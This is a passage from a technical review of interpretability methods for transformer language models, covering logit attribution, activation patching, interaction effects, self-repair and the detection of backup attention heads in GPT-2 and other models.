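Baroni and colleagues then removed the normalization's varying scale by replacing each standard deviation with a fixed average. They did this one part of the network at a time and kept training the model so that it could adapt. Replacing them all at once damaged the model beyond repair. The error was 0% in the finished model and 58% in a control model that had the same number of extra training steps but kept its normalization, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

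The 0% follows from the algebra, because the share and the direct-path effect have the same formula when the scale is constant. The 49% is more informative because it shows that shares in an ordinary model can add up exactly and still be far from the components' effects. The comparison covers only attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 model, so the error may differ for MLP layers and newer models.

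The exact effects are also those of a slightly different model, one without normalization. GPT-2 Small without normalization predicted text almost as well as the control, with a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.01. But the models without normalization were overconfident, and one likely reason is that a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer no longer had an effect. These neurons have large output weights but shift all logits by about the same amount, so they should get almost no share of a difference between two logits. They work through the normalization scale, like the component that wrote (0, 4). Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activity of any of three such neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization.

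*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats rescaling as a mild source of error because it is about the same for all heads at a given step and so doesn't change their ranking. Dividing every share by the same number does preserve the ranking, but removing a component changes that number by an amount that depends on the component. Removing a component with no direct share can therefore have a large effect by changing the divisor.

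### Credit for the last component to write

Direct logit attribution also ignores what a component does through later ones. Ferrando and colleagues write out a transformer with a single layer. Leaving out normalization, its logits are

Attn·W + MLP(Attn + x)·W + x·W

where x is the stream before the layer, Attn is the attention output and W is the unembedding matrix. The attention output appears twice, but its share counts only the first appearance. Anything it causes inside the MLP goes to the MLP's share. Suppose a head writes a vector that the unembedding ignores, and the MLP turns it into 2 points for the right answer. The head gets 0 and the MLP gets 2, although removing the head would cost those 2 points.

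*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that later heads may also amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. When they cancel it, the earlier head's direct share can have the wrong sign.

Measuring direct contributions favours late layers because they write more directly to the output. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines, the later half of the layers contributed about twice as much directly as the earlier half. But removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half, a much smaller difference than the direct contributions alone would suggest.

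### Passing credit back through nonlinear layers

Several newer methods try to credit earlier components or input tokens while making the credits add up exactly to the output. They have to handle two nonlinear steps inside each layer. An attention head uses the residual stream to compute weights for how much it copies from each earlier position, and an MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input.

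*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the stream into pieces, for example one per input token, and carries each piece forward through the network. UNPACK, the algorithm in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, starts from the direct shares at the output and passes them backwards through a graph of linear connections. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a change in probability among layers.

| Method | Total | Frozen | Divided by rule | Exact sum? |
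|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Logit | Final scale | Nothing | Yes, apart from biases |
| DePass | Logit | All scales, attention weights and neuron outputs | Each neuron's output | Yes |
| UNPACK | Logit | All scales, attention weights and neuron outputs | Credit at each head and neuron | No |
| IG-Lens | Change in probability | Each layer's residual stream | Nothing | Yes |

#### DePass

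With the scales and attention weights frozen, an attention head is linear, so each piece of the stream can be passed through it separately. Neurons are nonlinear, so dividing their output among the pieces requires a rule. DePass calculates how much each piece adds to a neuron's input, turns these amounts into positive weights with a softmax, and divides the neuron's output in proportion to the weights. Because the weights sum to 1, the shares add up to the neuron's full output.

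This rule can give credit to a piece that has no effect on a neuron. If two pieces add 1 and 0 to the input of a neuron whose output is 1, the rule assigns them 0.731 and 0.269 of that output. It also assigns a positive part of the output to a piece that lowers the neuron's input. Other rules would produce the same sum, and Hong and colleagues compare some of them with the softmax.

Hong and colleagues write that freezing the attention weights and neuron activations eliminates second-order effects. Freezing removes these effects only from the calculation, and the model still has them. For instance, if a word makes a head attend to a different position, the calculation doesn't credit the word with that change.

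DePass can still produce useful rankings. Hong and colleagues added false information to prompts, then masked the tokens that DePass ranked as contributing most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. The false information lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 58% to 10%. Masking with DePass raised it to 43%, compared with 26% for TACS, an earlier method that masks tokens according to each token's own internal signal. DePass did better than TACS in ten of twelve comparisons and worse for both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. These results support DePass's choice of tokens but give little evidence about whether the shares it assigns are the right size.

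#### The linear graph of UNPACK

UNPACK divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, in proportion to what each contributed. It then passes each part to the earlier components that wrote the relevant stream. For a head, one third of the credit goes through the value, which is the information the head copies, and one third each through the query and the key, which together determine where the head attends. UNPACK therefore credits components that influence where a head attends, which DePass does not, but the equal split is a convention.

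Dividing credit in proportion to contributions becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2, each contribution is divided by their sum, 1, so one unit of credit becomes shares of 3 and −2. Repeating this over many layers can produce very large numbers. UNPACK therefore uses a denominator of at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. That minimum is 4 here, so the shares become 0.75 and −0.5. They sum to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost.

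Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this minimum on 15 short texts with the same kind of deletion check as before. Without the minimum, the method conserved credit at each division, but its token ranking passed on 53% of the texts, about chance. With a factor of 0.2 or more, the ranking passed on all of them, though the test is small.

Chen and colleagues also compared UNPACK with connections that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by intervening on the model. Each text mentions two people, one of them twice, and the model has to continue with the other person's name. For example, it should continue "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". For each of three known connections, UNPACK found the expected type of head in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. The rankings exclude the first layer, whose heads received high credit on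 every prompt, even when no name was repeated. Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads act like a bias, and warn that a component with a large contribution may not be causally necessary.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes another backward method that leaves a residual. The method's normalized residual averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. The paper attributes logits rather than probabilities, partly because the softmax gradient is almost zero when a model is very confident.

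#### IG-Lens

IG-Lens works with probabilities. It applies the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax to the residual stream after each chosen layer, which gives the probability the target token would have if the network ended there. A layer's share is the increase in this probability since the previous chosen layer. The first chosen layer's share is measured from a baseline, the average stream over all positions in the text. The shares telescope, so they sum to the final probability minus the baseline probability.

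Nguyen defines each share as an integral of gradients between the residual streams at two layers. As in Integrated Gradients, the integral equals the difference between the outputs at its two ends, which here are probabilities. The default version of the method computes only this difference, so its exactness comes from subtraction. The method recomputes the normalization scale for each layer, so it doesn't need to freeze it.

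In Nguyen's example, a small Llama model answers that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, writing "Hanoi" as two tokens, "H" and "anoi". For "anoi", the shares of layers 12 to 16 are 0.025, 0.015, 0.180, 0.190 and 0.59, which sum to 1. The shares depend on which layers the user chooses. With only layers 12 and 16, layer 16 would receive 0.975.

The shares show when the output layer could first read the answer, which may be long after an earlier layer retrieved it. Nguyen acknowledges this and argues that one cannot have both the total effect of each layer and an exact sum. That is true when layers interact and their effects are measured one at a time, but Shapley values with layers as players would count effects through later layers and still sum to the total. They would also require many more model runs. Nguyen proposes an ablation experiment to test whether the layers with large shares matter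 causally, but reports no results.

### Additive factual recall

Direct shares sum to the logit in any transformer, so their sum is no evidence that a model combines information additively. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, made a more specific claim about how models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

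- Several components independently raise the correct answer's logit.
- The components favour different sets of answers.
- Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if single components would choose another.

They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit for "false" is always 1.5. Only a multiple of 6 raises the "true" logit to 2, above the logit for "false". The circuits' contributions to the logit are additive, although the decision requires both conditions.

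In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found four such mechanisms. When the prompt is about the country of the Colosseum, subject heads attend to "The Colosseum" and raise the scores of facts about it, such as Rome and Italy. Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise the scores of many countries. Italy scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Some subject heads raise the same facts whichever relation is in the prompt. One raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country.

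Chughtai and colleagues classified the heads by extending direct logit attribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its share can be split by position without a residual. They called a head a subject head if its average share from the subject tokens was more than ten times its share from the relation tokens, and a relation head if the reverse was true. This split shows which positions a head read from, but the information may have come from earlier positions. They note that subject information moves to the relation tokens, and that the split may mislead in longer texts.

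Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average. This supports part of this account because it suggests that the heads' output doesn't depend on the subject. But the dataset was small and handwritten, and the three conditions don't rule out interactions earlier in the network.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) tests additivity more directly, using prompts whose answer depends on a time reference. The model can use this reference through the subject tokens or read it directly at the final position. The researchers allowed both routes, each one alone, or neither, and measured the correct answer's logit minus a competitor's. These four conditions are enough to calculate the interaction term of the two routes. It was small, since the gains from each route alone added up to nearly the gain from both. This result could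 have been different, whereas direct shares always add up to the total. The test treated each route as a whole, so the components within a route may still interact.

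## Patching components: indirect, bypass and interaction effects

Direct shares come from a single run of the model, so they don't measure what would happen if a component behaved differently. Researchers test this by patching, which means running the model on two prompts and copying a component's activation from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them finds components that handle the difference between the landmarks and misses those that only handle English or locations.

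The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is the other one. The total effect is the output on the clean prompt minus the output on the corrupted prompt. The output is often a difference between two logits, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

### Causal mediation and the four runs

Patching is based on causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models and explains it with a medical example. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, which means it carries part of the drug's effect while the rest bypasses it. In a transformer, the change of prompt corresponds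 to the drug and the component to the aspirin.

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier components past it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in the same layer. Patching changes the component's output and leaves the bypass unchanged. The prompt and the component's output can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible runs.

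Suppose the output is Y = M·B, where M is the component's value and B is the value of its bypass. On the clean prompt M is 2 and B is 3, and on the corrupted prompt both are 1.

| Prompt | Component's value | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Writing the prompt first and the component's value second, the effects are:

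total = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 6 − 1 = 5

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 2 − 1 = 1

bypass effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 3 − 1 = 2

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) = 6 − 3 = 3

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2

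When one adds the denoising effect, the bypass effect and the interaction, the two mixed runs cancel and only the total remains. Adding the interaction to the denoising effect leaves the noising effect. Hence

total = denoising + bypass + interaction

noising = denoising + interaction

This is inclusion-exclusion for a game with two players, the component and its bypass. Denoising adds the component without the bypass, and noising removes the component while the bypass stays in place. The noising and bypass effects therefore always sum to the total, here 3 + 2 = 5, but only because the noising effect includes the whole interaction, which could equally be assigned to the bypass.

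Researchers use conflicting names for these effects. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". Vig and colleagues follow an older definition by Judea Pearl and use "natural indirect effect" for the denoising effect. In the example, the natural indirect effect would be 3 in one paper and 1 in the other. The procedure of overwriting a value from one input with the value from another also has several names. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it "interchange intervention", and other papers call it "causal tracing" or "resample ablation".

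Setting a component to its average activation measures the effect of removing it, but not a denoising effect or an interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that no single input produces the average activation, so there is no corrupted run to patch into.

### What each direction misses

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary for the behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and it depends on two components, A and B. Taking B as the bypass of A gives:

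| | Denoising A | Bypass | Interaction | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output needs both A and B | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

As with input features, adding component A alone (denoising) misses its contribution when the output needs both A and another component, B, and removing A alone (noising) misses it when either component is enough.

Their other example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising either the head or the neuron removes the correct answer. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head doesn't, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean value reflects the clean values of everything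 before it, so the effect attributed to the neuron includes the head's contribution.

In this example, if the answer is worth 1, the head and the neuron each have a noising effect of 1, so their effects sum to 2 while the total is 1. Yet the neuron doesn't interact with its bypass, since its denoising and noising effects are both 1. A component that has no interaction with its bypass can therefore still have an effect that doesn't add to those of other components.

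### When the interaction is small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a bound on the interaction. Let δM be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δB the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network applies to the residual stream to produce the output Y. Across the four runs, the residual stream lies at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δM and δB.

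The interaction is the effect of moving along δM when the bypass is clean, minus the effect of the same move when the bypass is corrupted. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once for each side of the parallelogram gives

interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The size of the interaction is therefore at most

‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

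For Y = M·B, the two lengths are 1 and 2 and the curvature is 1, so the bound is 2, and the interaction reaches it. The result requires Ψ to be smooth. Softmax, the usual normalization layers and activations such as GeLU are smooth, but ReLU is not.

The interaction is exactly zero if either the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the rest of the network adds the effects of the component and the bypass, however different the prompts are.

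Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the patched values of six heads from clean to corrupted. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when the curvature is fairly even.

They then ranked all the attention heads in several models twice, by average noising effect and by average denoising effect. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order. IOI stands for indirect object identification, the Alice-and-Bob task from the test of UNPACK, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

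| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changes number | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than, year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than, year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

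The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the best evidence that the choice of corrupted prompt matters, because the correlation falls from 0.919 to 0.509 with the same task and model. The lowest correlations may overstate the disagreement between rankings. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, so the many heads with almost no effect can lower it even if the two rankings agree on the important ones. In IOI, however, the rankings also disagree on the most important heads.

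Some test models have almost no interactions. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into a transformer, so researchers know in advance which components matter and can use the transformer to test methods for finding them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and pair of prompts in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass seldom interact. A patching method can therefore do well on these programs without being tested on the interactions found in trained language models.

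### Joint effects and cross-interactions

Researchers rarely stop at single components. They use the scores to choose a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, and then patch many components at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the noising effect of a set C is

joint effect of C = Σ over M in C of (noising effect of M) + Σ over subsets T of C with |T| ≥ 2 of (cross-interaction of T)

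For a pair of components, the cross-interaction is the effect of patching both minus the effects of patching each alone. Inclusion-exclusion extends this definition to larger subsets. The same identity applies to input features, but here it starts from the clean run and removes components instead of adding them.

This reverses the sign for pairs. If M and B in Y = M·B are treated as two components, noising each alone has effects of 3 and 4, and noising both has an effect of 5. Their cross-interaction is therefore −2, although the interaction of M with its bypass was +2. Once one component is gone, the other matters less if the cross-interaction is negative and more if it is positive. In the greater-than task, for example, ablating one early MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered the output by 0.374, ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so their cross-interaction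 is +0.216.

The most striking result concerns the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with their values on corrupted prompts, using 1,000 pairs of prompts, and measured the fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
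|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is missing, because they then push the model towards the wrong name.

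The circuit's effect is 129% of the total effect of all the heads. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and measures how much performance remains. Here that test measures only the loss of 1.44, so it can't show that the heads outside the circuit lower performance when the circuit is ablated.

Summing single-head effects can also mislead within the circuit. The published noising effects of its 26 heads add up to 5.66, but their joint effect is 4.75. If the single-head runs patched the same positions as the joint run, the cross-interactions within the circuit sum to −0.91. Interactions of opposite sign partly cancel in this total, and single pairs of heads have cross-interactions as large as −0.503 and +0.630.

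### Two unreliable rankings

Both rankings misplace important heads. The table shows six heads from the circuit, with ranks from 1 (most helpful) to 144 (most harmful). L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
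| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Detects the repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Writes against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underestimates the effect of heads that copy the right name. When one of these heads is ablated, other heads change what they contribute, which hides much of its effect. L9H6, for example, has the second-largest effect under denoising but ranks third from last under noising, because ablating it improves the output on average.

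Denoising undervalues the heads that find the repeated name. The corrupted prompts have entirely different names, so restoring one of these heads can direct later heads' attention to the right position, but the right name isn't there to copy. At a cut-off of 26 heads, noising keeps all nine heads of this kind, while denoising keeps only L5H5, in 19th place.

Using a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one doesn't solve the problem. If the two names are swapped, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings agree, but both prompts then contain a repeated name. L5H5 falls outside the top 26 in the noising ranking, although it came second with the other corruption. The two rankings may therefore agree only because the prompts don't test the mechanism.

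These failures affect automated searches too. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a procedure that starts at the model's output and patches one incoming connection at a time with its corrupted value. It keeps the connections that matter and repeats the test on the components they come from. If two connections can replace each other, each may seem unimportant when tested alone.

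Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it, because its sign and size are fairly consistent among heads with the same role in the IOI circuit. They concede that this circuit is unusually modular and that the consistency may not hold elsewhere. Even in this circuit, the reported interaction is an average over very different prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

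A head's interaction with its bypass also doesn't identify which components the head interacts with. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions with their bypasses. But L5H5 has a cross-interaction of −0.503 with L8H6, because L8H6 relies on information from L5H5. L10H7 does about half as much harm once L8H6 is removed, and the cross-interaction between those two heads is +0.630. Only tests on pairs or groups can distinguish these cases, and 144 heads already make 10,296 pairs.

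### Near-additivity in the gender-bias study

The 2020 study by Vig and colleagues seems to contradict these findings. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They measured the ratio of the probability of the continuation "was screaming" to that of "was caring", then changed "she" to "he". They also set each head's attention weights to their values from the other prompt.

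Two different sums came out nearly right:

- For each head, the denoising and bypass effects approximately summed to the total. This requires the noising and denoising effects to be equal, and a line fitted through the two had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance.
- The separate effects of all the heads summed to within 0.7% to 11.3% of the effect of changing all the heads together.

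Vaidvanathan and colleagues use their bound to explain the result for single heads. Changing one pronoun moves both the component and its bypass only a little, so the interaction between them must be small. The gender-bias correlation of 0.603 in their test is compatible with this explanation, because a few heads with large effects can dominate a fitted line, while a rank correlation counts every head equally.

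The output scale is another reason. A ratio of two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. When effects are small, adding and multiplying give nearly the same total. The total effect in GPT-2 small was an increase of about 0.25, or 25%. If two components contribute equally to that increase in logits, each alone raises the ratio by 0.118, and the sum of 0.235 is only about 6% too low.

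The totals were much larger in the study's experiment on neurons, and the effects of single neurons added up to only a small fraction of them. Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together gave 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act synergistically.

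Some of that synergy probably comes from the scale used to measure the effects. If two components contributed equally in logits to an increase of 112.3, each alone would give an increase of only 9.6, for a sum of 19.3. With thousands of small contributions, the gap between the sum and the total would be even larger. Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses with other metrics and found similar patterns, but the checks they show don't include this comparison. Measuring the effects as logit differences would show how much of the gap remains.

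### Cumulative direct and indirect effects

*Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) proposes direct and indirect effects that sum exactly to the total effect without a separate interaction term. The paper starts from a paradox in medical statistics. Suppose smoking X raises blood pressure M by the same amount, so M = X, and the damage to the heart is X·M. Raising X from 0 to 1 increases the damage by 1, and a standard decomposition attributes the whole increase to the indirect effect through blood pressure. When X falls from 1 back to 0, the same decomposition attributes the whole decrease to the direct effect. The damage depends only on the interaction between X and M, and the decomposition assigns it to a different route depending on the direction of the change.

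Their solution divides the change in X into tiny steps. At each step, they measure the direct effect with the mediator held at its current value and the indirect effect with the direct route held at its current value. They then sum each effect over all the steps. By the chain rule, the two sums add up to the total effect, as in the proof that path methods are complete. In the smoking example, each route gets 1/2, whichever direction X changes in.

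For Y = M·B, if both values move from corrupted to clean at a steady pace, the component gets 2 and the bypass gets 3, for a total of 5. As with other path methods, a different path would divide the interaction differently.

Unlike a dose of cigarettes, a prompt can't change gradually from "she" to "he". A researcher could move the tokens' embeddings along a line, but the intermediate points are not words. For a change with only two levels, Kawakami and Tian average the effects measured in the two directions. In a network, this means averaging the component's denoising and noising effects, which gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and leaves 3 for the bypass. These are the Shapley values when the component and the bypass are treated as the two players.

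This restores an exact sum for one component and its bypass, but not for a list of components. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the neuron would get credit for the total effect because the whole effect passes through it, and any credit given to the head would be added to that total. Kawakami and Tian leave multiple mediators to future work, and they didn't test neural networks. Their only real data concern smoking and heart rate in 224 men, and the confidence interval of every estimated effect includes zero.

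Epidemiologists have another approach for several mediators. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (2019) describes how Vansteelandt and Daniel split a joint indirect effect into one part for each mediator and another for the mediators' dependence on one another. The split doesn't require knowing which mediators influence which. In a transformer, the order of the layers already determines much of this, and the number of mediators is the harder problem.

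## Redundant components and joint removal

Removing components one at a time is least informative when one component can replace another. As with input features, if either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1, removing only one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The residual is then the entire output, and a researcher who ranks components by their single effects will put both at the bottom.

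If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output, Shapley values give each component 1/2. They give the same shares if the output needs both A and B. To switch the behaviour off, a researcher must remove both components in the first case but only one in the second, so the shares don't show how many to remove. The shares also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. If any one of ten components is enough, each gets 1/10.

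Often the two components have unequal roles, and one may act only as a backup for the other. Suppose the primary component writes 1 to the output, and the backup writes 1 only when the primary's contribution is missing. The removal effects are still 0 and the Shapley values are still 1/2 each. But the direct shares, which count what each component writes in the intact model, are 1 for the primary and 0 for the backup.

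### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the most likely token's logit and how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers. The fall was smaller for most prompts and layers.

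When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from training with dropout, but this model was trained without it.

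Removing a component can have no effect even when it has no backup. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy circuits in which removing a component doesn't change the output. In one, a later component replaces the lost contribution. In the other, a later component always cancels the contribution, so the output is zero with or without it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer often do much of the repair. It examined single attention heads on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

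Normalization can also produce some of the repair, even if no component changes what it writes. Suppose three components write (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the logit is the first coordinate of their sum divided by the sum's root mean square. The stream is (4, 3), the logit is 1.131, and each of the first two components has a direct share of 0.566. Removing one of them leaves (2, 3), which has a smaller root mean square, so the logit falls only to 0.784. The drop of 0.347 is 39% less than the removed component's direct share.

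### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup heads are in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Alice-and-Bob task, where the model must name the person mentioned only once. Three primary heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier researchers identified eight more that do this when the three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets the outputs of these heads to zero and measures the fall in the margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's and equals 2.57 in the intact model.

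| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Random set of equal size | roughly equal to the joint effect | – | about 1 |

Within each group, the single effects nearly sum to the group's effect. Removing both groups together has an effect of 1.30, while removing each alone has effects of 0.28 and 0.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. The random set is a weak comparison because most heads have little effect on any one task, so a random set has little interaction to measure.

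With the two groups as players and all 11 heads removed as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0.64 for the primary heads and 0.66 for the backups. In the intact model, however, the direct shares are 2.52 for the primary heads and 0.57 for the backups. The Shapley values are nearly equal because they also count what the backups would contribute if the primary heads were removed.

Direct shares also show that the eight known backups provide only about half of the compensation among attention heads. After the primary heads are removed, the backups' combined share rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and the combined share of the other 133 heads rises slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of the remaining compensation probably comes from heads that normally write against the right name and do so less once the primary heads are gone.

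### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups for a given set of primary components, S. The method has three steps:

1. Remove a candidate component u from the intact model and record the change in every logit.
2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record the further change that u causes.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

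In symbols, with z(M) for the list of logits after removing the components in M,

score(u) = E[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − E[z(∅) − z({u})]

Here E measures the size of a change c in the logits:

E(c) = Σ over tokens of p·(c − c̄)², averaged over prompts

where p is a token's probability in the intact model and c̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Shifting all logits by the same amount therefore counts as no change. The score doesn't require knowing the right answer, only the primary set.

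#### Why intact-model scores can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some scores computed on the intact model can't detect a dormant backup. Their example has the output

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 if the primary works and 0 if a researcher has removed it, and b is the backup's activation. A third component, n, has no effect on the output. Both b and n are 1 in the intact model.

When q = 1, the output is 1 regardless of b, so removing the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. The same is true of the irrelevant component n. Any score that depends only on a component's own activation, derivative and single removal effect therefore gives the backup and n the same value. When q = 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers it by 1, while removing n still changes nothing.

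The proof doesn't rule out every alternative to removing the primary. A path method that raises q and b together from 0 to 1 gives each a share of 1/2, because the derivative 1 − q is positive until the end of the path. The proof also doesn't rule out methods that look for components that tend to be active together, because it covers only scores that treat each component separately.

A second proof connects the method to inclusion-exclusion. Removing S changes u's effect by the sum of all interaction terms that contain u and at least one member of S. With three primary heads there are seven such terms, and the method measures their sum without calculating each one. It keeps the interaction separate from u's own effect instead of dividing it among components, and the scores don't sum to the total. A score of zero doesn't rule out an interaction, because the score compares the sizes of the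 effects and ignores their signs. For example, if removing u lowers a logit by 1 in the intact model but raises it by 1 after S is removed, the score is 0.

#### Results

The main test was whether the method ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133, where 0.5 is chance.

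| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the primary heads | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
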